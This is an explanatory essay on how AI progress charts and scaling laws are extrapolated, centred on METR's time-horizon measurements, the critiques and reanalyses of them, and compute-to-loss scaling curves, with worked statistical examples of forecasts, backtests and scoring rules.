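# Trend extrapolation as persuasion and as forecasting: AI progress charts, the record of technology trends, and standards for judging them

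## What separates a forecast from a trend used to persuade?

Trend extrapolation is the practice of fitting a curve to past data and extending it beyond the last data point. It is a method of technology forecasting, which the US government began to organise as a discipline after the Second World War to learn which technologies would matter to the military. The usual textbook example is Moore's law, which treats the past rate of improvement in computer processing as a predictor of future performance, according to the National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010). People now extrapolate progress in artificial intelligence the same way. They plot a measure of AI performance over time, fit a line, and read off the date at which it reaches a level that matters to them. Then they use the date to argue for investment, regulation, a slowdown or calm.

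The same extended trend line can be a forecast or a means of persuasion, depending on what the speaker commits to. Understanding the difference takes a few ideas from statistics, about half of which can be illustrated with the example of a growing child.

### Fitting a curve and extending it

Suppose a parent measures a child on every birthday from age four to eight and gets 102, 108, 115, 121 and 127 centimetres. A fitted trend is the line or curve that comes closest to such points by some stated rule. The usual rule, least squares, picks the line with the smallest total of squared vertical gaps between line and points, which here rises 6.3 centimetres a year. Extending the line to age nine gives about 133 centimetres, a sensible guess, but extending it to age thirty gives 2.66 metres, which is implausible because people stop growing well before then.

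The data and the fit were fine, but the line fails because children stop growing, and childhood measurements don't show that they will. The National Research Council makes the general point that extrapolation can work well, but forecasters have to consider what drove the past trend, because the old data will predict poorly if those drivers change a lot.

Many measures of AI grow exponentially, meaning they rise by equal multiples rather than equal amounts over equal periods. The natural way to state the pace is the doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double. A quantity that starts at y₀ and has a doubling time T reaches y₀ × 2^(t/T) after time t. With a doubling time of seven months, it is four times as large after fourteen months and about 3.3 times as large after a year.

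Exponential growth looks almost flat for a long time on an ordinary axis, then shoots up. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal multiples, so the step from 1 hour to 2 hours is as tall as the step from 100 hours to 200. Exponential growth therefore appears as a straight line, and its slope gives the doubling time.

The AI chart that people quote most often has such an axis. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the time horizon against each model's release date and found a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months.

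A doubling time also converts a gap in size into a gap in months. Kwa and colleagues estimate that time horizons at 80% success are four to six times shorter than at 50%. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord reasoned that in fourteen months models will do with 80% success what they now do with 50% success. Fourteen months is two doublings, which close a fourfold gap. A sixfold gap would take about eighteen months.

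### From one hour to a working month

If today's model has a time horizon of one hour, a successor would need about 7.4 doublings to reach a working month, which Kwa and colleagues count as 167 hours (log₂ 167 ≈ 7.4). That would take about 52 months at seven months per doubling, or about 27 months at 3.6 months per doubling, roughly the pace that some analysts estimate for recent models.

| Doublings | Task length | Months elapsed, doubling time 7 months | Months elapsed, doubling time 3.6 months |
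|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 8 hours | 21 | 11 |
| 5 | 32 hours | 35 | 18 |
| 7 | 128 hours | 49 | 25 |
| 7.4 | 167 hours | 52 | 27 |

The forecast date is more sensitive to some inputs than to others. If the starting model's true horizon is two hours instead of one, the date moves earlier by one doubling, or seven months at the slower pace. The doubling time matters far more. Kwa and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days for it, which over 7.4 doublings means a wait of 40 to 58 months. The definition of the target matters too. With the same data and trend line, defining "a month" as the 730 hours on the calendar requires 9.5 doublings and makes the date about fifteen months later.

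No quantity doubles forever. The standard model of growth that slows is the sigmoid, or logistic curve, which starts almost exponentially, slows after its inflection point and levels off at a ceiling. If 1% of households own a new appliance and ownership doubles every year, the share after three years is 8%. On a logistic curve with the same early growth and a ceiling of 100%, it is 7.5%, a difference no ordinary survey would detect. After seven years the exponential gives 128%, which is impossible, and the logistic gives 56%.

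Everyone knows the ceiling for households in advance, but nobody knows it for AI, and the early part of the curve is little help in finding it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the institute updates its measurements, explains that METR does not fit a logistic curve because growth has shown no sign of slowing and small differences in early data would produce wildly different ceilings. Someone who extends the exponential has no evidence from the fit that it will last, and someone who predicts a plateau may well be right eventually without having any idea when it will come or how high it will be.

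### Grading an extrapolation

A single extrapolated number will almost certainly be wrong, so a careful forecaster gives a prediction interval, a range that should contain the future value with a stated probability. For the child, it might be "between 131 and 136 centimetres at age nine, with 80% probability". If the parent makes many such forecasts, about four in five should come true.

A forecast's interval covers only the sources of error its maker included. Kwa and colleagues calculated an 80% probability that models with a one-month horizon would arrive between mid-2028 and mid-2030. They obtained that range by altering their data thousands of times and refitting the trend line each time. It reflects the limited number of tasks and models and some choices of method. It leaves out future changes in the trend and doubt about whether test tasks resemble real work. They say these account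 for most of their uncertainty, so the full margin of error is wider than two years.

A backtest applies a forecasting method to earlier data only and compares its forecasts with what followed. Fitting a line to the child's first three heights gives 121 centimetres at seven and 128 at eight, against actual heights of 121 and 127. The method passes the backtest easily, yet it would predict an adult height of well over two and a half metres. A backtest can show that a method worked under past conditions, but not that those conditions will continue.

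Probability forecasts need to be graded with a proper scoring rule, which gives forecasters their best expected score when they state what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that rain tomorrow is 70% likely. The Brier score, one such rule, squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for none), so lower scores are better. Saying 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, and saying 100% gives 0.30. Without the squaring, the expected scores would be 0.42 and 0.30, and the rule would reward exaggeration. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used a set of proper scoring rules to compare ways of calculating METR's numbers, fitting each method to part of the results and grading it on the rest.

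### What the speaker commits to

A forecaster names a quantity, a date and a range, so anyone can check the forecast against the outcome. On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, forecast the longest 50% time horizon that any model would have at the end of the year. The best model then had a horizon of about five hours. At the long-run pace of a little under two doublings a year, the horizon would have reached somewhat less than 20 hours. Because recent growth looked faster, Cotra chose a median of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. By March a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) judged the January forecast much too conservative.

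Even this forecast will be hard to score. The estimate of 12 hours came with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Since May, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and nearly all of Cotra's range lies above that. A forecaster has to pick a quantity that somebody will still be able to measure when the forecast comes due.

A speaker who uses a trend to persuade extrapolates it to move an audience towards a belief or an action, without making a claim that anyone could later score. The quantity, date and range may all be missing. In February 2026, *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026), a news story from the British radio station Coast FM, reported that, according to METR, AI is "getting twice as good" roughly every seven months. The underlying trend is real, but it measures the length of software tasks that AI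 can complete with a 50% chance of success, not how "good" AI is. Thomas Kwa, first author of the original paper, had objected to this kind of reading a month earlier in a note for METR (2026). Kwa wrote that doubling this length, called the time horizon, does not double the degree of automation, because an AI that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each rescue will then take more human labour.

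So an honest forecast based on a true trend can also be used to persuade, without any change to the chart. Kwa and colleagues attached a date, an interval and several warnings to their trend line. Researchers, engineers and businesspeople then posted screenshots of it on X. *Against the METR graph*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, says these posts usually imply that models are improving so fast that they may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers.

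To tell a forecast from a trend used to persuade, the audience should check whether the speaker has said anything that could turn out wrong. Wanting to influence a decision does not by itself make the speaker's purpose persuasion rather than forecasting. The National Research Council holds that a technology forecast exists to aid decisions, and that it succeeds if those decisions turn out better than they would have without it, even if the forecast was inaccurate. On that view, every good forecast is meant to influence someone's decision.

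Many real cases fall between forecasting and persuasion. In November 2026, METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up research at the AI company Anthropic. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, drew from it a "naive extrapolation" to superintelligence within a year, on the stated condition that the acceleration compounds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, extrapolated to recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves AI without human help, in perhaps less than a year. The article also said that "we could stop the labs" and that the estimates could be wrong. Both writers gave a rough date with caveats, but neither gave a probability. Cotra's condition also makes the extrapolation harder to score, because if the acceleration does not compound, the extrapolation does not apply and cannot be counted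 as wrong.

### Three claims that people run together

Someone who points at a rising line and says "so AI will do your job by 2030" is claiming that the past data follow this curve, that the curve will continue, and that a given height on the chart means a given outcome in the world. Speakers often leave this last claim, the linking assumption, unstated. Kwa and colleagues stated it. Their forecast that AI will complete month-long software tasks depends on the trend continuing and on performance on their tasks carrying over to real ones.

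The evidence for METR's trend in past data is fairly good. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the measurements to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons of individual models were much less certain. A systematic error as large as the differences between human testers would shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. The newest horizons are the least certain, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

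None of this establishes that the curve will continue. If Anyone Builds It's question-and-answer page *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?* gives the rule of thumb that a line that has been straight for many years often stays straight for another year or two. That gives some support to a forecast of next year's time horizon, but much less to a forecast of 7.4 doublings.

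The same page, which accompanies a book warning that superhuman AI could kill everyone, challenges the linking assumption with the example of perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Anyone can extrapolate the trend in perplexity, but nobody could have said beforehand how well a model with a given perplexity would play chess. People had to build the model to find out. The book therefore does not use charts to predict when the danger will arrive, although a chart with a date on it would have suited its case.

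Construct validity is how far a measure captures the thing it is said to measure. It is a concern even for time horizons, which look easier to interpret than perplexity because their unit is hours of human work. METR says that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs. The test tasks are mostly software work, a newcomer with no background could attempt them, and a computer can mark the results, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. Equal distances on the logarithmic axis are also not equal steps in difficulty. Fithian calculated from 228 tasks and 26 AI models that moving from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

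The linking assumption can be wrong even when the chart is accurate. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark-based time horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google had published on work inside their own companies. At 80% success, the benchmark-based figures were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. These multiples should be treated with some caution because Naam estimated the benchmark horizons from a different index, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. But a gap of that size would make a prediction about jobs badly wrong even if the benchmark trend held.

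People who expect little from AI also need a linking assumption. Those who say "it is only a benchmark" are claiming that a model could score much higher and change little outside the benchmark, and that claim needs evidence.

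## What does the best-known AI progress chart measure?

Each point on METR's chart is an estimate of how long skilled people need for the software tasks that one AI model completes half the time. METR infers this time from thousands of test runs by AI models and several hundred timed attempts by people. The choices it makes in doing so affect how much people can learn from the chart about jobs or the pace of research.

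### How METR turns test results into hours

METR starts with a set of tasks. Kwa and colleagues describe the original 170. Of these, 66 take a person no more than 30 seconds, such as picking the shell script (a file of commands) out of four files. Another 97 take between a minute and 30 hours. For example, fixing a bug in a molecular simulation takes about nine minutes, and writing a script that converts data between formats takes 56. The remaining seven are machine-learning research problems that METR rates at eight hours each. A program marks every answer, which keeps the marking consistent but rules out work whose quality only a person can judge.

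Next, METR recruited professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and timed them on the tasks. They made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in all. On the tasks of a minute or longer, 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. METR sets a task's length at the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow tester than an ordinary average does. If one tester takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long, while an ordinary average would give two and a half. METR had no human times for 21 tasks, so its researchers estimated their lengths.

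AI agents then attempt the same tasks. An agent is a model plus the software that lets it run commands and use tools. Each agent tries each task about eight times, and METR records every run as a success or a failure. If a task is scored on a scale, METR sets the pass mark at human level.

For each agent, METR then fits a logistic curve of success against the logarithm of human time:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

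Here p is the probability that the agent succeeds at a task, and t is the time the task takes people. For each agent, the fit estimates h, the time horizon, and β, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, log h − log t is zero and σ(0) is one half, so the horizon is the task length at which the fitted probability of success is 50%.

For example, OpenAI's o3 model had a horizon of 110 minutes. A β of 0.86 (using natural logarithms) would make its 80% horizon one-fifth as long, a typical ratio for the models Kwa and colleagues tested. The curve would then give o3 an 80% chance of success on a 22-minute task, 50% on a 110-minute task and 20% on a task of about nine hours.

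Finally, METR plots each model's horizon on a logarithmic axis against its release date and fits a straight line by least squares. The line has the form log h = a + b × date, where h is the horizon, and the doubling time is log 2 divided by b. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and o3 had one of 110 minutes. That is an increase of 11.7 doublings, or about one every six months. The fitted line gives a doubling time of seven months, partly because o3 lies well above it.

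Release dates are used only in this last step. Drew Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, point out that the method for producing the horizons therefore does not assume growth. They do not dispute that the horizons have grown exponentially.

### From seven months to 3.6

METR announced the seven-month doubling time in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, where it also cautioned that agents at the time could not reliably do fairly low-skill computer work such as remote executive assistance. There were already signs of a faster pace. When Kwa and colleagues used only models from 2024, the doubling time was 143 days, a little under five months.

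METR (2026) released version 1.1 of the chart in January 2026, with 228 tasks. The number of tasks that take eight hours or longer rose from 14 to 31, which narrowed the error bars on the newest models, but METR had timed people on only five of those 31. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an outside reanalysis of this version, finds a doubling time of about four months, but also that several curves that imply very different futures fit the data equally well.

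The new version soon had too few long tasks to measure the best models precisely, too. METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with error bars from 8.5 to 55 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Only five of the 228 tasks were at least 16 hours long. When a model passes nearly every task, its estimated horizon depends on a few long tasks and on the assumed shape of the curve. For example, correcting a mistake in METR's modelling cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of older models less, according to a March research note from METR (2026).

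Kinniment and colleagues published the current update on 20 November 2026. It adds open-ended tasks and other tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than any in the earlier set. Citing the news site The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

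| Version | Tasks | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, March 2025 | 170, none longer than 30 hours | about 7 months, for models from 2019 to 2025 |
| 1.1, January 2026 | 228, none longer than 30 hours | about 4 months, in an outside reanalysis |
| Update, November 2026 | adds much longer and more open-ended tasks | about 3.6 months, as reported |

The original chart gave a doubling time of seven months, but Faisal and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) both say it gave four. The reported pace has nearly doubled since 2025, though part of the difference may come from the change of tasks. A reader of either source would think that the pace had hardly changed.

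The new doubling time also depends more on guesswork, because most of the human times in the new set are estimates. Suppose the best model's horizon appears to rise from 4 hours to 40 hours in a year, which is one doubling every 3.6 months. If people would need only half the estimated time for the longest tasks, the horizon actually rose to 20 hours and the doubling time is 5.2 months. If the estimates are too low, the true doubling time could be shorter than 3.6 months. Tom Cunningham of METR had raised this problem about the apparent acceleration in 2025, when most of the longer tasks already lacked measured human times.

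The models did worse on the open-ended tasks. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers judged none of the designs good enough to use. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Their evaluation designs have improved, though. METR rated the best recent ones, from Anthropic's Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. A few such tasks are not enough to fit a trend, and Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects that trends on work that is hard to check will remain difficult to establish.

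Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, works best on tasks where a program can check for success. Most of the tasks in METR's chart are of this kind, so the chart may show AI progress where it is fastest. This matters for claims that AI will soon automate AI research, which depends on judgments such as what to study next.

### What the hours do not mean

A five-hour time horizon means that an AI can replace five hours of human labour with a 50% success rate, as Thomas Kwa explained in a January 2026 note for METR. It does not mean that the AI can work alone for five hours. The AI usually takes much less time than the person would.

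A five-hour horizon also doesn't mean that someone can safely hand over any task shorter than five hours. Kwa points out that some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, because failures are harmful or hard to spot. On the example curve for o3, 98% success corresponds to tasks of little more than a minute, and METR cannot check that part of the curve. Kwa estimates that measuring 99% horizons would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task lengths, almost none of them faulty, whereas version 1.1 had 228 tasks in total.

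A model's 80% horizon can fall when the model improves on very long tasks that it previously almost always failed, even if it has not become worse at anything. Two parameters determine the whole fitted curve, so its top and bottom cannot move independently. Improvement on the longest tasks makes the whole curve flatter, which can lower the 80% horizon.

A 50% horizon is also closer to a mixture of tasks that the model nearly always passes and tasks that it nearly always fails than to an even chance on each task. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if the runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs by one AI on one task would be all successes or all failures. The actual share was 83%. This is better for users than random failure if they can tell which kind of task they have, but the horizon doesn't help them tell.

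The hours are imprecise even as an average. METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. At seven months per doubling, going from the low end of that interval to the high end would take about two years. Kwa wrote that he did not know whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5, and that it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. Newly announced records often beat the previous one by about that much.

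A horizon also applies only to the kind of task METR tested. When METR applied the method to other fields, horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. At seven months per doubling, that gap equals three to four years of progress. Kwa put Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

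Very long horizons are also hard to define. METR's original tasks were self-contained, but most months-long projects involve other people. Kwa asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager, or could do that person's whole job alone. The test results can't settle this because none of the tasks involved repeated human feedback.

After all these caveats, Kwa stands by the long-run trend, in which the horizon doubles every six or seven months, and by the straight-line extrapolation to a one-month horizon in about 2030. He considers these the paper's important results and the horizon of any single model much less important, because errors in the test change the slope much less than they change the individual horizons. If the test happens to contain unusually easy tasks of a given length, for example, every model looks better, so all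 the points move in the same direction.

### Is a task that takes people longer also harder for AI?

The chart expresses AI ability in human hours, which makes sense only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. Nguyen and Fithian tested this in October 2026 on the version 1.1 results using item-response theory, treating the AI models as pupils and the tasks as exam questions. The method comes from educational testing and estimates pupils' ability and the difficulty of the questions together, from the pattern of right and wrong answers.

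METR's formula assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time it takes people. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the shape of the relationship from the data. The result was close to a straight line over most of the range, but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that takes people 25 minutes was hardly harder for AI than one that takes 3.

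A model whose horizon rises from 4 to 15 minutes moves up the chart by nearly two doublings, or 13 months of progress at the long-run pace, while its chances of completing a task of any given length barely change. The adjustment shifted some early models' horizons outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. The new curves also predicted results on tasks left out of the fit better than the straight-line version did, on all 12 measures the two statisticians tried.

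The dates at which models reached horizons of a few minutes matter little now. The larger worry is the top of the chart. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why longer tasks, if someone built them, would keep to a straight line, since there could be another flat stretch or a steep one. METR published its longer tasks a month later. If there is a flat stretch beyond 30 hours, progress will appear to speed up there, and if there is a steep one, progress will appear to stall, even if the underlying pace stays the same.

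They also point out that an expert set the human time for 29% of the tasks, because METR could not get valid measurements. In their checks, they assume without testing that these times are accurate and that the tasks resemble real work.

They also plotted each AI's estimated ability directly, without converting it into hours, and stretched the scale to match METR's. The points were almost identical to METR's published horizons, closer than their own improved horizons were. So METR may have been measuring general ability at software tasks, with human hours as an imperfect name for the units. The steady rise doesn't depend on the units being hours, but a claim such as "AI can now do a week's work" does.

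### Can anyone trust the human times?

Nathan Witkin argues in Transformer that METR's benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers, and that "the METR graph cannot be saved".

Part of Witkin's case is that the tasks lack much of what makes real work difficult, such as other people, scarce resources and mistakes that cannot be undone. Kwa and colleagues scored their own tasks for this kind of messiness, and Witkin observes that no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. He would have made that the headline result. He also found that of the 35 task families he could identify in the main collection, 11 had public solutions, so models may have seen the answers in training.

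Kwa and colleagues answer the objection about messiness by saying that models do worse on messy tasks but improve at a similar rate on them. This supports the doubling time, but it also means that the horizons are too high for messy work. The comparison covers only METR's own tasks, all of which a program can mark. Naam's analysis of companies' data on their own staff's work suggests a wider gap. Nobody has measured how much leaked answers helped the models.

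Witkin's stronger objection is to the times METR recorded for humans. METR found its testers mainly through its staff's professional contacts, and ended up with about three successful attempts per task. It paid testers by the hour, with bonuses for success and for being the fastest, so Witkin argues that most of them earned more by going slowly. They were also working on unfamiliar material. METR watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit. This may partly explain the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found, since the time someone spends reading instructions is a poor measure of how hard the task is for a machine.

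METR also had outside contractors make some repairs to its own code, which took them 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. If that ratio held for all the tasks, o3's 110 minutes would be 6 to 22 minutes for someone who knew the code. The AI's success rates fitted the contractors' times and not the staff's. An AI agent is also new to the code, so this doesn't make the contractors' times wrong. But the "human hours" on this chart are those of a skilled person new to the code, and an employer who reads them as an experienced employee's hours will overestimate what the AI can replace.

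Defenders of the chart usually argue that none of this affects the trend. If every human time is ten times too long, correcting the error lowers the whole line by the same distance on a logarithmic axis and leaves its slope unchanged. AI then reaches any given horizon 3.3 doublings later, or about two years at the original pace. One reader similarly replied to Witkin that the interesting part is the straight line, not the numbers on the vertical axis.

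Witkin answers that the errors are probably not the same everywhere. Expertise can't save much time on a one-minute task, but it could save a great deal on a ten-hour one. Better-qualified testers would then reduce the measured length of long tasks more than short ones, and the line would be less steep. This is a good argument, and its effect can be roughly estimated. If experts need the same time as METR's testers for a one-minute task and a fifth of the time for a ten-hour task, the ten-hour task becomes a two-hour one, the distance between the two tasks falls from 9.2 doublings to 6.9, and a doubling time of seven months becomes a little over nine. If experts need only an eighteenth of the time for the ten-hour task, the doubling time becomes about 13 months. Growth would still be exponential, at roughly half the published speed.

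METR calculated its confidence intervals as though the human times were exact, and Witkin took this to mean that the real uncertainty was enormous. ErnestScribbler's November 2026 reanalysis tested this by including the uncertainty in the human times. The horizons' confidence intervals became 14% wider, which is noticeable but far from enormous, and no variation in the reanalysis changed the doubling time much. Even the systematic error that could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 equals only eight or nine months of progress at seven months per doubling.

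The reanalysis also found a bias that counts against Witkin's argument. METR ignores failed attempts when it estimates how long a task takes, although someone giving up after six hours is evidence that the task takes longer than that. Counting those attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. Leaving them out may therefore offset any overestimate of task times caused by the testers' unfamiliarity with the work.

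These variations all use the same tasks, and the choice of tasks can matter more. Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real repairs to public software, and got a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from 2024. They suspect that the time estimates for the easier repairs are too low. Defenders of the chart often cite such results as proof that many independent measures show exponential growth. Writing in Transformer, Witkin disputes that the measures are independent, because many of the other benchmarks also rely on guesses of how long tasks take humans, and AI companies train their models hard on all of them. The results show exponential growth, but at different speeds.

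ErnestScribbler describes a bias that could change the doubling time. If METR's stronger testers did the harder tasks, the measured times for long tasks are too short relative to those for short tasks, and horizons have grown faster than the chart shows. Witkin's argument about expertise implies the opposite. Nobody outside METR can test whether stronger testers did the harder tasks, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data.

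## What do scaling curves show, and what do they leave out?

Before a company spends heavily on training a model, it wants to know what it will get for the money. METR's chart is little help because its horizontal axis is calendar time. Companies rely instead on scaling laws, which are fitted relations between the resources used to train a model and its prediction error. These laws can forecast the error quite well, but most people who cite them want to know what the model will be able to do, and that takes a further inference from error to ability.

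The error is called pretraining loss. In pretraining, a language model learns from a huge amount of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. If the model gives probability p to the token that comes next, its loss on that token is −ln p. Its pretraining loss is the average of these losses over text it has not trained on. A model that gives every correct token a 50% chance has a loss of 0.69, and one that gives each about a 71% chance has half that, 0.35. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 0.69 equals a perplexity of 2, as if the model were always choosing between two equally likely tokens.

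### Why halving the error takes a million times the compute

Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues made scaling laws famous with *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained language models of many sizes and found that loss falls as a power of compute, the number of arithmetic operations spent on training:

L = k × C^(−0.05)

Here L is the loss, C is the compute, and k is a constant that depends on the text and the kind of model. Halving L means doubling C^0.05, which takes 2^20 (about a million) times as much compute.

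| Compute, compared with the first model | Loss (first model = 100) | Drop from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | |
| 10 | 89 | 11 |
| 100 | 79 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 71 | 9 |
| 10,000 | 63 | 8 |
| 100,000 | 56 | 7 |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 6 |

If both axes are logarithmic, these points form a straight line that slopes gently down, and nothing about it suggests diminishing returns. On ordinary axes, the same points drop steeply and then nearly flatten. The loss falls from 100 to 56 over the first tenth of the horizontal axis and from 56 to 50 over the rest.

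*The Scaling Paradox* (Toby Ord, 2025) points out that AI improved remarkably fast as companies scaled up compute, even though the scaling law that encouraged them to do so describes very poor returns. One possible explanation is that spending grew so quickly that even poor returns added up. Another is that a small drop in loss can be very useful in practice. The scaling law can't show how much of the progress each explanation accounts for, because it has no term for usefulness.

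The million-fold figure also depends on the formula. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted a curve with a floor, a level of loss that no amount of compute can get below. The floor exists because some text, such as a stranger's phone number, is impossible to predict. They put it at 1.69 for their text. By their formula, their own model Chinchilla had a loss of about 1.94, so the floor made up about 87% of its loss and no amount of compute could have halved the total. By their exponents, halving the part above the floor takes roughly 60 to 140 times the compute, far less than a million times.

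Hoffmann and colleagues also showed that a scaling law applies only to the way of training it was fitted to. Developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. Chinchilla, with 70 billion adjustable parameters, outperformed a DeepMind model four times its size that was trained with about the same compute. Anyone who had extrapolated from the older way of training would have overestimated the compute needed to reach a given loss.

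This has happened again since, on a larger scale. In December 2026 McCandlish, now chief architect at Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used less than 10^26 operations, and many far less. The figure appears in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the fullest news report on the disclosures. Kaplan, now the company's chief science officer, attributed this to better algorithms, which he said have come to matter more than raw compute. California's and New York's AI safety laws both set the threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 operations, so several of the strongest models of 2026 would fall below it.

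### From loss to ability

A public argument from scaling laws usually has two steps. The first goes from compute to loss, a relationship researchers have measured many times. The second, from loss to useful ability, is an assumption.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, took both steps in the essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). He measured progress by "effective compute", which combines the compute used with gains in algorithmic efficiency, and counted it in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. An algorithm that reaches the same result with a tenth of the compute adds one order of magnitude. By his count, effective compute grew by between four and a half and six orders of magnitude from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and would grow by about five more by the end of 2027. He then matched models to school ages, with GPT-2 as a preschooler and GPT-4 as a smart high-school student. He reasoned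 that another jump of that size would produce a system able to do the work of an AI researcher, and wrote that expecting this "just requires believing in straight lines on a graph".

The graph had straight lines for compute and for efficiency, but the school ages came from his own impression of three or four models. Effective compute also depends on the result it is supposed to explain. Researchers estimate algorithmic efficiency from the performance that models reach with a given amount of compute. If models improve faster than expected, the estimate of effective compute rises too, so model performance is unlikely ever to contradict the line.

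His near-term predictions have done better than you would expect from that criticism. He wrote that models would outpace many college graduates by 2025 or 2026. They have done so on software tasks that a program can check, where the best models now finish work that takes a skilled person about a week. His deadline for an automated AI researcher is still a year away, and the evidence so far is mixed. METR judged even the best recent AI-designed evaluations only borderline.

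The compute forecast has fared worse. Aschenbrenner expected the largest training runs to use 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as GPT-4 by the end of 2027. He put GPT-4 at between 8 × 10^24 and 4 × 10^25 operations, so a Claude model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations used at most about 12 times as much. Other companies may have used far more, and he did expect large gains from algorithms. Still, models reached roughly the ability he predicted with much less compute than he expected, which is a problem for an argument based on counting inputs.

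Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, observed that lawmakers in the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and China were largely relying on a similar assumption, that more pretraining leads to more capable AI. Caputo thought this was out of date because pretraining might be "hitting a wall" and companies were turning to reasoning, in which a model works through a problem at length before answering.

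### OpenAI's loss curve

Until late 2026 outsiders had to guess whether progress in pretraining had stalled, because companies treated their loss figures as trade secrets. On 22 November OpenAI published the loss of its models since GPT-3.5. In the accompanying essay, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) described most AI methods as ways of harnessing the intelligence that comes from training a model to predict text. He therefore proposed that the industry use loss as a shared measure.

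The loss curve is close to flat for a long time and then drops. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. GPT-4.5, a larger model, was the main exception. Loss began to fall quickly with GPT-5.3. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 0.761, and an unreleased model from November reached 0.732. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-4o gave the correct token a probability of about 40% on average and the November model about 48%.

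In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) took the data as support for the title's claim. That is right for 2026, but the loss had plateaued earlier, at least at OpenAI. People who talked of a plateau were wrong to expect the loss to stay flat. Some also expected ability to stall, but OpenAI's models improved a great deal during the flat years. *Scaling laws and likely limits to AI* makes the general point that a measure of progress can reach its limit without AI capabilities doing so.

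METR analysed the curve two days later in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), which fitted two straight lines to it, leaving out the unreleased model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. METR has since given a range of four to ten times, depending on the fitting method.

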